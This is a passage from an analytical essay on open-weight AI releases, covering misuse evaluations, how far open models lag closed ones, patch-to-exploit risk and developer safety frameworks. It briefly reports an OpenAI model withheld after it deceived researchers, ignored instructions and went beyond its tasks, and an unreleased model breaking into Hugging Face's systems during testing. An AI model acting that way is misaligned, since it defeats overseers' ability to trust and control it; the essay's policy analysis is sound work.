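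The reply also depends on facts that a releaser should have to show. It is much easier to check that others have released an equivalent model than that they will. EleutherAI thought it futile to keep models like GPT-3 from the most dangerous people, yet the public waited two years for a downloadable model of GPT-3's size. Even when an equivalent exists, Williams and colleagues argue that a second dangerous model adds no misuse risk only if people who want to do harm know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can complement each other. A famous company that releases an easy-to-use model may add considerable risk even if an equally capable but obscure one is already online.

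### What developers could measure

Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. Much of this would take little extra work. A developer that has modified its own model to find the worst case could modify the two or three strongest open-weight rivals in the same way, which would correct the bias in OpenAI's study. It could also run the tests on an older model, kept as a fixed reference, and publish how much its own model's results differ from the rivals' and from the older model's.

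Testing the people developers worry about would cost more. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that evaluators often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. Zhang proposes that they specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The two main biology studies show why this matters. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team with millions of dollars but tested only the model. Hong and colleagues tested real people, but only beginners working alone for eight weeks with closed models. Neither study shows how far a small, competent group would get with a modified open-weight model.

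Developers rarely measure how much a model helps defenders, although they often give this as a reason to release it. A trial could give one group of hospital laboratories or software maintainers an open-weight model, give another group the best closed service they could realistically get, and compare how quickly each solves the same problems. If the group using the closed service did just as well, publishing the weights would add little defensive value to offset the risk.

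Trials with people are too slow to run before every release. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by then developers had released stronger models. But a large trial every year or two could show which written tests best predict success in the laboratory. Developers could then use those tests on each new model, including copies modified so that they no longer refuse requests.

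## How far open models lag behind closed ones, and what the delay is worth

A developer that expects somebody else to publish an equivalent model soon is predicting a short lag between a capability's appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Open-weight models have so far caught up with each generation of closed ones. If that continues, withholding a model's weights can delay misuse of its abilities but can't prevent it. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what defenders get done in the meantime.

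### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several studies of this kind. The table compares three of them with two by other researchers.

| Published | Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | The best available since January 2023 | 3.5 months on average |
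| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | The best available from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, at release | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, seven weeks after release | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, four weeks after release | 3 months |

Epoch AI's general estimates use an index that combines many tests into one score. The October 2025 average lag has a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and individual gaps varied even more. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

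The May 2026 figure depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous because an open model can count as level despite a lower score. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. Changing the rule for ties therefore made more difference than the apparent increase from three months to four, so that increase is weak evidence that the gap widened.

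Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of the open model GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

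The range of four to seven months applies only to the stronger of the two open models AISI tested. The other, DeepSeek V4-Pro, got less far in the simulated network than a closed model that was seven months older and itself below the frontier. DeepSeek's weaker result matters little for misuse, since anyone can download the stronger model.

Epoch AI's October estimate shows a longer lag for open models in hacking than AISI's does, but much of the difference comes from the date used to measure it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The lag is six to seven months if counted back from mid-October, but about four to six if counted back from 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights, which is close to AISI's range.

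Raschka's estimate shows the same effect. He used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. On the same index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and R1 was 130 days behind.

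These measurements could understate the lag in two ways. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Closed developers also have unreleased models. Raschka measures the lag from when a closed model becomes publicly available, so a restricted model like Mythos Preview would not count. A measure used to judge restraint should start when the developer first has the capability. AISI's tests may instead overstate the lag, because it did not try to maximize the open models' performance.

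All of these estimates also measure the age of the closed models that open ones have just matched, but a developer deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know how long that model will stay ahead. AISI warned that its results do not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 made the general gap look very small. Moonshot AI announced the model, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on 17 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests. It was behind Fable 5, but Anthropic had started selling that model less than six weeks earlier. Dean Ball of OpenAI acknowledged that K3 appeared to be very good, even as he warned against a world dominated by open-weight models.

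Later tests were less favourable to K3. On the index Raschka used, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot released the weights on its planned date, 95 days earlier was 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. K3 would then have been no better than GPT-5.5 overall, although Moonshot's own results generally put it ahead.

The difference was much larger in hacking. When American and British government institutes tested K3 on the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, it never achieved the most severe outcome, running any code it liked. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. K3's score of 32 per cent must have come from partial credit for earlier steps.

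A general index is a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability will become publicly available. In late July, K3 was about three months behind overall but far behind at building exploits. A month later, GLM-5.3 had closed much of the gap in exploit building.

### Why the lag is short

Published methods such as DeepSeek's recipe for R1 help other developers catch up. Training a model to a given level of ability also takes much less computation than it used to. By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train Llama 3.1 405B. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on Epoch AI's index after about an eleventh as much computation. A developer that starts a few months behind can therefore reach the same level with far fewer chips.

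The supply of chips is also growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. Since 2022, about 10 per cent of the total has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States. A tenth of a fast-growing total is enough to train strong models, but it does not explain how Chinese developers stay so close to rivals with far more. Moonshot was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing K3.

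Distillation may explain part of the difference. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models.

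The two governments had already discussed the matter in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

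The second view fits the public evidence better. The small models trained on R1's outputs showed that distillation works. But DeepSeek's method also improved a Qwen model released before o1, and GLM-5.3's hacking skills reportedly came from practice on security tasks. None of this rules out large-scale copying, and American officials may have unpublished evidence of it.

If distillation matters even moderately, a developer that withholds its weights but sells access still contributes to open-weight capability. Suppose a rival needs three months to copy a skill from a model's answers. If the developer serves only vetted partners for the first four months, the rival gets the skill after seven months instead of three. Hiding the model's reasoning and blocking accounts that collect answers in bulk could also lengthen the delay, though neither would affect the other causes of the short lag.

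### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose defenders close a fixed share r of the remaining weaknesses every month. After t months they have closed a share 1 − (1 − r)^t of the original weaknesses. The table shows this share for slow, moderate and fast rates of repair.

| Share of remaining weaknesses closed each month | Closed after 4 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
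| 2% | 8% | 11% | 22% |
| 10% | 34% | 47% | 72% |
| 30% | 76% | 88% | 99% |

If 10 per cent of the remaining weaknesses are fixed each month, the first six months remove 47 per cent of the original total and the next six only another 25. A long delay is therefore less valuable per month than a short one, unless the last weaknesses to be fixed are the most dangerous. The rate of repair matters at least as much as the length of the delay. Four months at 30 per cent a month remove slightly more weaknesses than a year at 10 per cent.

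Fixing half of a system's flaws can reduce the risk of attack by much less than half, or by much more, depending on how many flaws the attacker needs. If a company's systems have five flaws, each with a 10 per cent chance of being repaired in any month, and an attacker needs only one, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one remains after six months. If the attacker needs two particular flaws together, the chance that both remain is only 28 per cent. A head start is therefore worth more for well-designed software, where one flaw is rarely enough for an attack.

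The lag also isn't entirely the result of restraint. Closed developers would keep most of their weights private for commercial reasons anyway, so we should credit a safety decision only with the extra time it adds. For a releaser like Z.ai, that time depends on when the next open model of similar strength appears. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 68 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's, and early results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better at this kind of hacking. If so, withholding GLM-5.3 would have protected people for about ten weeks, enough to close roughly a fifth of the weaknesses at the moderate rate.

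### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing is the best available test of how defenders use a head start. Its partners found flaws in their own software, while Anthropic searched open-source projects and kept a public record of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217, about 0.6 per cent, as fixed.

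Most findings had not reached anyone who could repair them. In October Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The company described this human review as its bottleneck. But repairs were slow even after review. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic had reported 2,096 flaws to maintainers by early September. At a rate of 10 per cent a month, maintainers would have repaired about 400 of those by November, but Anthropic's record shows only 15 new fixes in that time.

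The record probably misses many repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic also didn't update it from May to September. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the 217 marked fixed in the record. Since developers often publish such entries together with a repair, the true number of repairs may be considerably higher. But it would have to be many times higher to approach the table's moderate rate for open-source software.

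Better tools for finding flaws will not solve this alone. Anthropic's new scanning service sends findings to projects that sign up, and VulnCheck says this shifts the work of checking them to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, paying people to check reports and write fixes would probably have helped more than another ten thousand findings did.

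Whether those months were worth much is disputed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought a release would have accelerated existing trends and led to more security incidents, but no sudden disaster. His main evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" then followed. Lambert still largely holds his view but says he is nervous about it.

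GLM-5.3's first weeks are weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By late August defenders had had almost five months to prepare, so a quiet September would also be expected if the head start had worked. The low number of recorded fixes counts against that explanation for open-source software, but it is weak evidence about the large companies that repaired their own products. The October disclosures are ambiguous too, because many came from people who found and repaired flaws before an attacker used them.

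### When a repair reveals the flaw

A published patch protects only those who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched. Companies have to test that an update won't crash their systems, and many updates require downtime.

Anthropic showed in June how much AI could speed up such attacks. It gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model turned them into eight working exploits. The model built another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

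By October an openly available model could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The researchers worked offline and used only information available when each version came out. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack let a web page read files from a visitor's computer.

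Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. But a beginner could not have repeated the work for $1,000, because the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked their requests, which they had presented as a security exercise.

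In the attacks on the newest versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine a flaw revealed by a repair with a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. This is the favourable case in the arithmetic above, where an attack needs two flaws and closing either one stops it. It also shows that defenders can benefit from testing an open model after its release, although they would have been safer if somebody had found the flaw before attackers could download GLM-5.3.

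These results mean that defenders should use a head start to get repairs to users, as well as to find flaws. A repair that reaches users while the strongest models are still restricted is of little use to attackers, but if it is published after an open release, attackers can try to exploit the flaw before users update. If defenders find thousands of flaws during the head start and repair them only afterwards, they could even create a dangerous period when many repairs are public but not yet installed. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep repairs private until they are ready to ship and then deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 built its attacks in less time than that.

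### Defences that take years

Browsers are unusually easy to protect because their makers can update hundreds of millions of copies remotely. Hospitals and factories often depend on equipment that they cannot switch off or replace quickly. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week.

Some defences also give little protection until they are complete. If a defence takes T months to build and the head start lasts D months, people remain exposed for T − D months after the release. With a six-month head start, a three-month project finishes in time, a one-year project leaves people exposed for six months, and a five-year project leaves them exposed for four and a half years, only a tenth less than with no head start.

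That is a serious limitation in biology, where developing a vaccine or improving the ventilation of public buildings can take years. A six-month delay could still save many lives if the capability is dangerous enough, but defenders would be almost as unprepared at the end as at the beginning. To protect people until such defences are ready, developers would have to withhold the capability for years, much longer than any lag measured so far.

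## How one developer's release changes what others are willing to withhold

Few developers will withhold a model for years if a rival's release can persuade them to stop withholding it. A rival's release can end their restraint even if it doesn't give the public what they withheld. A cautious developer may relax its restrictions because its safety policy allows this once a rival has released a model, because it is losing customers, or because its staff conclude that caution no longer achieves anything.

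### Safety policies that make exceptions for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires before deploying a dangerous model. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat.

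In the April 2025 post introducing the current version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The framework says OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then require weaker safeguards in that area of capability, but only if:

- it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
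- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it is very easy to meet when the rival has published weights, because almost any filter on OpenAI's own service would be more protective than safeguards that users can remove. The main protection is therefore OpenAI's judgment about overall risk, and the company has a commercial interest in finding that risk small. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

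OpenAI does not seem to have invoked the clause, although it could have made a case for doing so after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. One of the framework's definitions of High capability in cybersecurity is automating the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 arguably does this, and its safeguards are far weaker than OpenAI's.

However, a rival's release can influence OpenAI without OpenAI invoking the clause. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this factor has made a difference. The lack of any announcement is therefore only weak evidence that rivals' releases have had no effect.

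Rivals have less influence over when OpenAI must apply safeguards in the first place. In biology, OpenAI compares how much a model helps novices with how much the tools available in 2021 did, so equivalent models published by rivals don't affect whether it reaches the High threshold on this test. Meta's first framework, by contrast, included existing AI models in its baseline.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) gives two reasons: a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Neither reason involves a rival's release. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September 2026, and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

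### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It made an exception for other developers' behaviour only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

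In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that total risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

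Anthropic also wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen". It was responding to what it expected rivals to do, and it was worried about weak protections in general, whether or not the rivals published weights. The change therefore shows that a developer can weaken a commitment because it expects rivals to be careless, before any of them has released anything. It is not evidence that a particular open-weight release led a developer to weaken a commitment.

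Anthropic kept its commitment to protect its services against people seeking known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, whatever other companies do. It did so even though an open-weight model of equal ability would undermine those protections more directly than it would undermine a pause in training.

Some of the remaining commitments depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match them, delaying if necessary.

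A single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match. The promise to delay when in the lead is also hard to trigger if rivals are only a few months behind, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that none of them will catch up "soon". Anthropic's policy therefore contains the weakest-link problem it was meant to address, though one company probably could not avoid this without promising to wait indefinitely.

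Anthropic added a procedural check. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning about competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. This is a better check than OpenAI's reliance on its own leadership, but Anthropic does not promise to remain more protective than those competitors.

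By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy three more times without restoring the old commitment. In the April revision, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it considered a pause appropriate. That freedom has some value, but competitors and the public cannot rely on it as they could on a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and raises the question of why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. If other companies reason this way, the change will weaken their restraint too.

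Google DeepMind had already warned, in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, since some protections achieve little unless everyone applies them. Unlike OpenAI, it did not set conditions for relaxing its protocols. The company has revised the framework twice since, most recently to version 3.1 in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the latest revision an improvement overall, but criticises it for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether a rival's release had influenced one of the company's decisions.

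### How OpenAI reacted to R1

Competition can change a company's behaviour even when no written clause provides for it. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but R1 can't explain that date because OpenAI had announced in December that it was aiming for the end of January.

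On the day o3-mini came out, a Reddit user asked Altman about publishing weights. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing strategy was not the highest priority. At the end of March, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2. OpenAI released it as gpt-oss in August.

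R1 probably contributed to that decision, most likely by turning an old plan into a priority. The press had reported in May 2023 that OpenAI was preparing an open model, and Altman said in March 2025 that the company had long been considering one but other priorities took precedence. Meta and Alibaba had also been attracting developers with open-weight models well before R1. When gpt-oss came out, Altman stressed that people could now build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. That sounds like a response to Chinese models in general, of which R1 was the best known.

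OpenAI also kept some restraint when it changed its policy. It delayed gpt-oss in July to run more safety tests, and although it released gpt-oss in response to competition, it withheld its strongest model.

R1's effect on how companies display reasoning was small and partly temporary. Users could read R1's full chain of thought, and many asked OpenAI for the same. During the Reddit discussion, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said the company would show more, but that showing everything would help competitors distil its models. In early February OpenAI began giving o3-mini users a more detailed account of the model's reasoning, but not the original text. R1 was probably an important cause of this change.

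Other companies soon moved in the opposite direction. Google had shown the reasoning of an experimental Gemini model in December 2024, before R1, but replaced the full text with summaries in May 2025. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then mostly showed summaries for Claude 4 in May. These reversals within months suggest that R1 did not force competitors to be open about reasoning. Their desire to prevent distillation seems to have been stronger than the pressure to match DeepSeek.

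Meta is another counterexample, since it became less open after R1 even as Chinese developers kept publishing strong models. A company can respond to open competition by releasing its own weights, but it can also decide that selling access to a closed model will earn more.

### Restraint that survived strong open models

In September 2026, a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and cited safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says the Wall Street Journal had reported that during testing the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and people expected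 it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

This shows that a company under strong competitive pressure can still withhold a finished model. But it gives little evidence about whether open-weight releases weaken restraint, because the danger came from the model's own conduct. If an OpenAI model deceives its users, the harm is the same whether or not another developer has released GLM-5.3. An unreliable agent is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the model as well as a safety reason. And OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell.

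OpenAI's handling of the first Astra model is more relevant, because misuse was one of the dangers. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability and was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

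Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 while this was happening and published the weights on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and required stronger safeguards for the model's release. OpenAI was adding protections just as a rival published a model with very few. It had its own reasons to be careful after the Hugging Face breach, and GLM-5.3 was much weaker than a model at the Critical level, so the release had not made OpenAI's precautions pointless. Still, the case is some evidence that one careless release is not enough to make a leading company relax its safeguards.

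Anthropic and OpenAI also kept their registration requirements for the models most capable of building exploits. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 by then, so GLM-5.3 cannot have caused that wider access.

### "Others will release it anyway"

A developer may also become less willing to withhold a model because it expects others to publish an equivalent anyway. That is a good reason if the equivalent will appear just as soon and a second model adds no further harm, but the developer is assuming that the others' decisions are already fixed.

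Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and must decide at the same time whether to publish them. If at least one publishes, the public suffers harm worth 100, no matter how many others publish. Each release also produces benefits worth 15. A developer that cares equally about harms and benefits should publish if the expected harm it adds is less than 15. That expected harm is 100 multiplied by the chance that none of the other four publishes.

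| Chance that each of the other four publishes | Chance that at least one of them does | Expected harm the fifth adds | What the fifth should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 66 | Withhold |
| 30% | 76% | 24 | Withhold |
| 40% | 87% | 13 | Publish |
| 60% | 97% | 3 | Publish |

Publishing becomes the better choice for a developer once it thinks each of the others is more than about 38 per cent likely to publish. If all five developers think this, all five publish, causing harm of 100 for total benefits of 75. If they all expect the others to withhold, each compares a harm of 100 with a benefit of 15 and withholds. Either expectation comes true because everyone acts on it. When all five publish, each has reasoned correctly about its own choice, but the group is worse off by 25 than if all had withheld.

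This is why developers' statements about their future conduct matter. When a company announces that it may relax if its rivals do, it gives them a reason to think it will, which could push them past the 38 per cent mark. OpenAI's requirement to confirm that a release has happened is valuable because a developer that waits for confirmation will not set off the process by guessing wrongly about the others.

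The argument is much stronger if one of the five is certain to publish, perhaps because it has committed itself to openness. The harm of 100 will then happen anyway, and each of the other four can add benefits of 15 without adding harm. If those four held back, they would give up benefits of 60 without preventing any harm. The argument is then not self-defeating, and the group can do better only by persuading the fifth not to publish.

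Even then, the argument supports publishing only after that developer does. Z.ai could have expected a rival to match GLM-5.3 soon, but by releasing first it still gave attackers access to those capabilities weeks earlier. A developer that is confident a rival will release a comparable model can wait for that release and lose only the benefits of releasing earlier.

Developers can also cite the expected spread of a capability as a reason to widen access without a public release. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI predicts that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long. It therefore argues for giving trusted defenders wider access to AI tools, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

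## Are the releasers over-optimistic or do they dissent on principle?

Cautious developers who want to persuade another company to hold back a model need to know why the company plans to release it. Evidence about the danger might stop a company that has underestimated the risk, but it would do much less to stop one that releases models for political reasons or for profit.

### Three explanations of a release

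An optimistic outlier shares the goals of developers that withhold their models but underestimates the harm of release. A principled dissenter judges much the same facts by different values, or rejects the theory that leads the others to expect harm. A commercial releaser benefits from openness regardless of the risk to the public.

Suppose a release would give the public 10 units of benefit but might lead to a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. Cautious developers estimate a 2 per cent chance of disaster, so the expected harm is 20 units and they withhold the model. Three other developers could still decide to publish the same model.

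| Developer | Reasoning | Result | Chance of disaster above which it would withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer | Benefits of 10, expected harm of 20 | −10 | 1% |
| Optimistic outlier | Puts the chance at 0.5%, so expected harm is 5 | +5 | 1% |
| Principled dissenter | Accepts the 2%, but values spreading power at another 15 | +5 | 2.5% |
| Commercial releaser | Accepts the 2%, but counts only its profit of 3 and the twentieth of the harm that it would have to pay for | +2 | 6% |

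The unilateralist's curse applies only to over-optimistic releasers, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good. A commenter on the forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* infers that if the agents have different values or incentives, the theory no longer implies that the act will happen too often. Releases may still happen too often by the cautious developers' values, which releasers who dissent on principle don't share.

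Under the principle of conformity, the optimist should give weight to the others' judgment, because their disagreement is evidence that the optimist is mistaken. The dissenter can treat their disagreement as evidence about the risk, but not about how much it matters who controls AI. A few companies that would lose customers to open competitors are poor judges of that question, and a vote among everyone affected would carry more authority. The principle covers only people acting for the common good, so it does not apply to the commercial releaser. Liability would work better for that company. If it had to pay for half of any harm instead of a twentieth, its expected cost would rise from 1 to 10 and it would withhold the model.

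A dissenter who rejects the other developers' theory of risk is harder to classify. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers is a question of fact, so a releaser who wrongly believes that they do is over-optimistic. But companies that accept the same theory also share any error in it, so agreement among a dozen of them is weak evidence that they are right.

### The reasons releasers give

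EleutherAI shared most of its opponents' aims. When it set out to copy GPT-3, it called AI safety one of the most important problems to work on. Its main reason for publishing was that safety researchers without much money needed the weights of a large model. It thought the danger was small because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. It also suspected large companies of "security theatre", since selling access through a commercial service cost them little and let them claim credit for safety. EleutherAI and its opponents disagreed mostly about facts, so it closely resembles the agents in the unilateralist's curse, although there is no good evidence that its estimate of the danger was wrong.

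Mark Zuckerberg's open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, gave all three kinds of reason. He wrote that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform, and that publishing Llama would not undercut its revenue because Meta did not rely on selling access to models. He also argued that outside scrutiny makes open models safer, and that large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off small attackers running the same models. Finally, he wanted to keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

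Mark Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026 put the political argument first. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". According to Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026), Zuckerberg reasons that people do not share one set of values, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent towards everyone. His example is a courtroom, where the only person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an enormous advantage, which would disappear if everyone had one.

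Platformer objects that this treats safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether anyone can control the systems. Comparing misuse to a courtroom is also misleading. Opposing lawyers do the same kind of work under rules that a judge enforces, but owning the same model doesn't let neighbours restrain someone who spreads a virus.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejected the theory of risk more directly. He has long argued that language models lack the understanding and planning that a dangerous superintelligence would need. In 2023 he warned that campaigns based on fear of AI would lead to a few companies controlling the technology, which he considered the real catastrophe.

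DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons for open release in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that a closed model gives only a temporary lead and that the company loses nothing by publishing. He also said that publishing earns respect and attracts talented engineers, who enjoy seeing others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and wanted Chinese companies to contribute technology after long taking it from others.

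None of these reasons concerns risk. Minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked in July 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that the dangers of very advanced AI never came up. Liang has not confirmed that the leaked record is genuine, and the investors may not have asked. Still, the omission matches the interview. He seems to have left harm out of the argument rather than judged it to be small. The theory of the curse does not cover this case, because it assumes that every agent makes an estimate.

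Chinese developers give different reasons for releasing weights. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source maintainers deserve the best defensive tools, a claim about the public good that evidence could refute. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, one of its engineers, Justin Wong, wrote that the company wanted recognition and help from outside developers. He also thought that publishing the weights would force it to meet a higher technical standard.

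### The July 2026 letter

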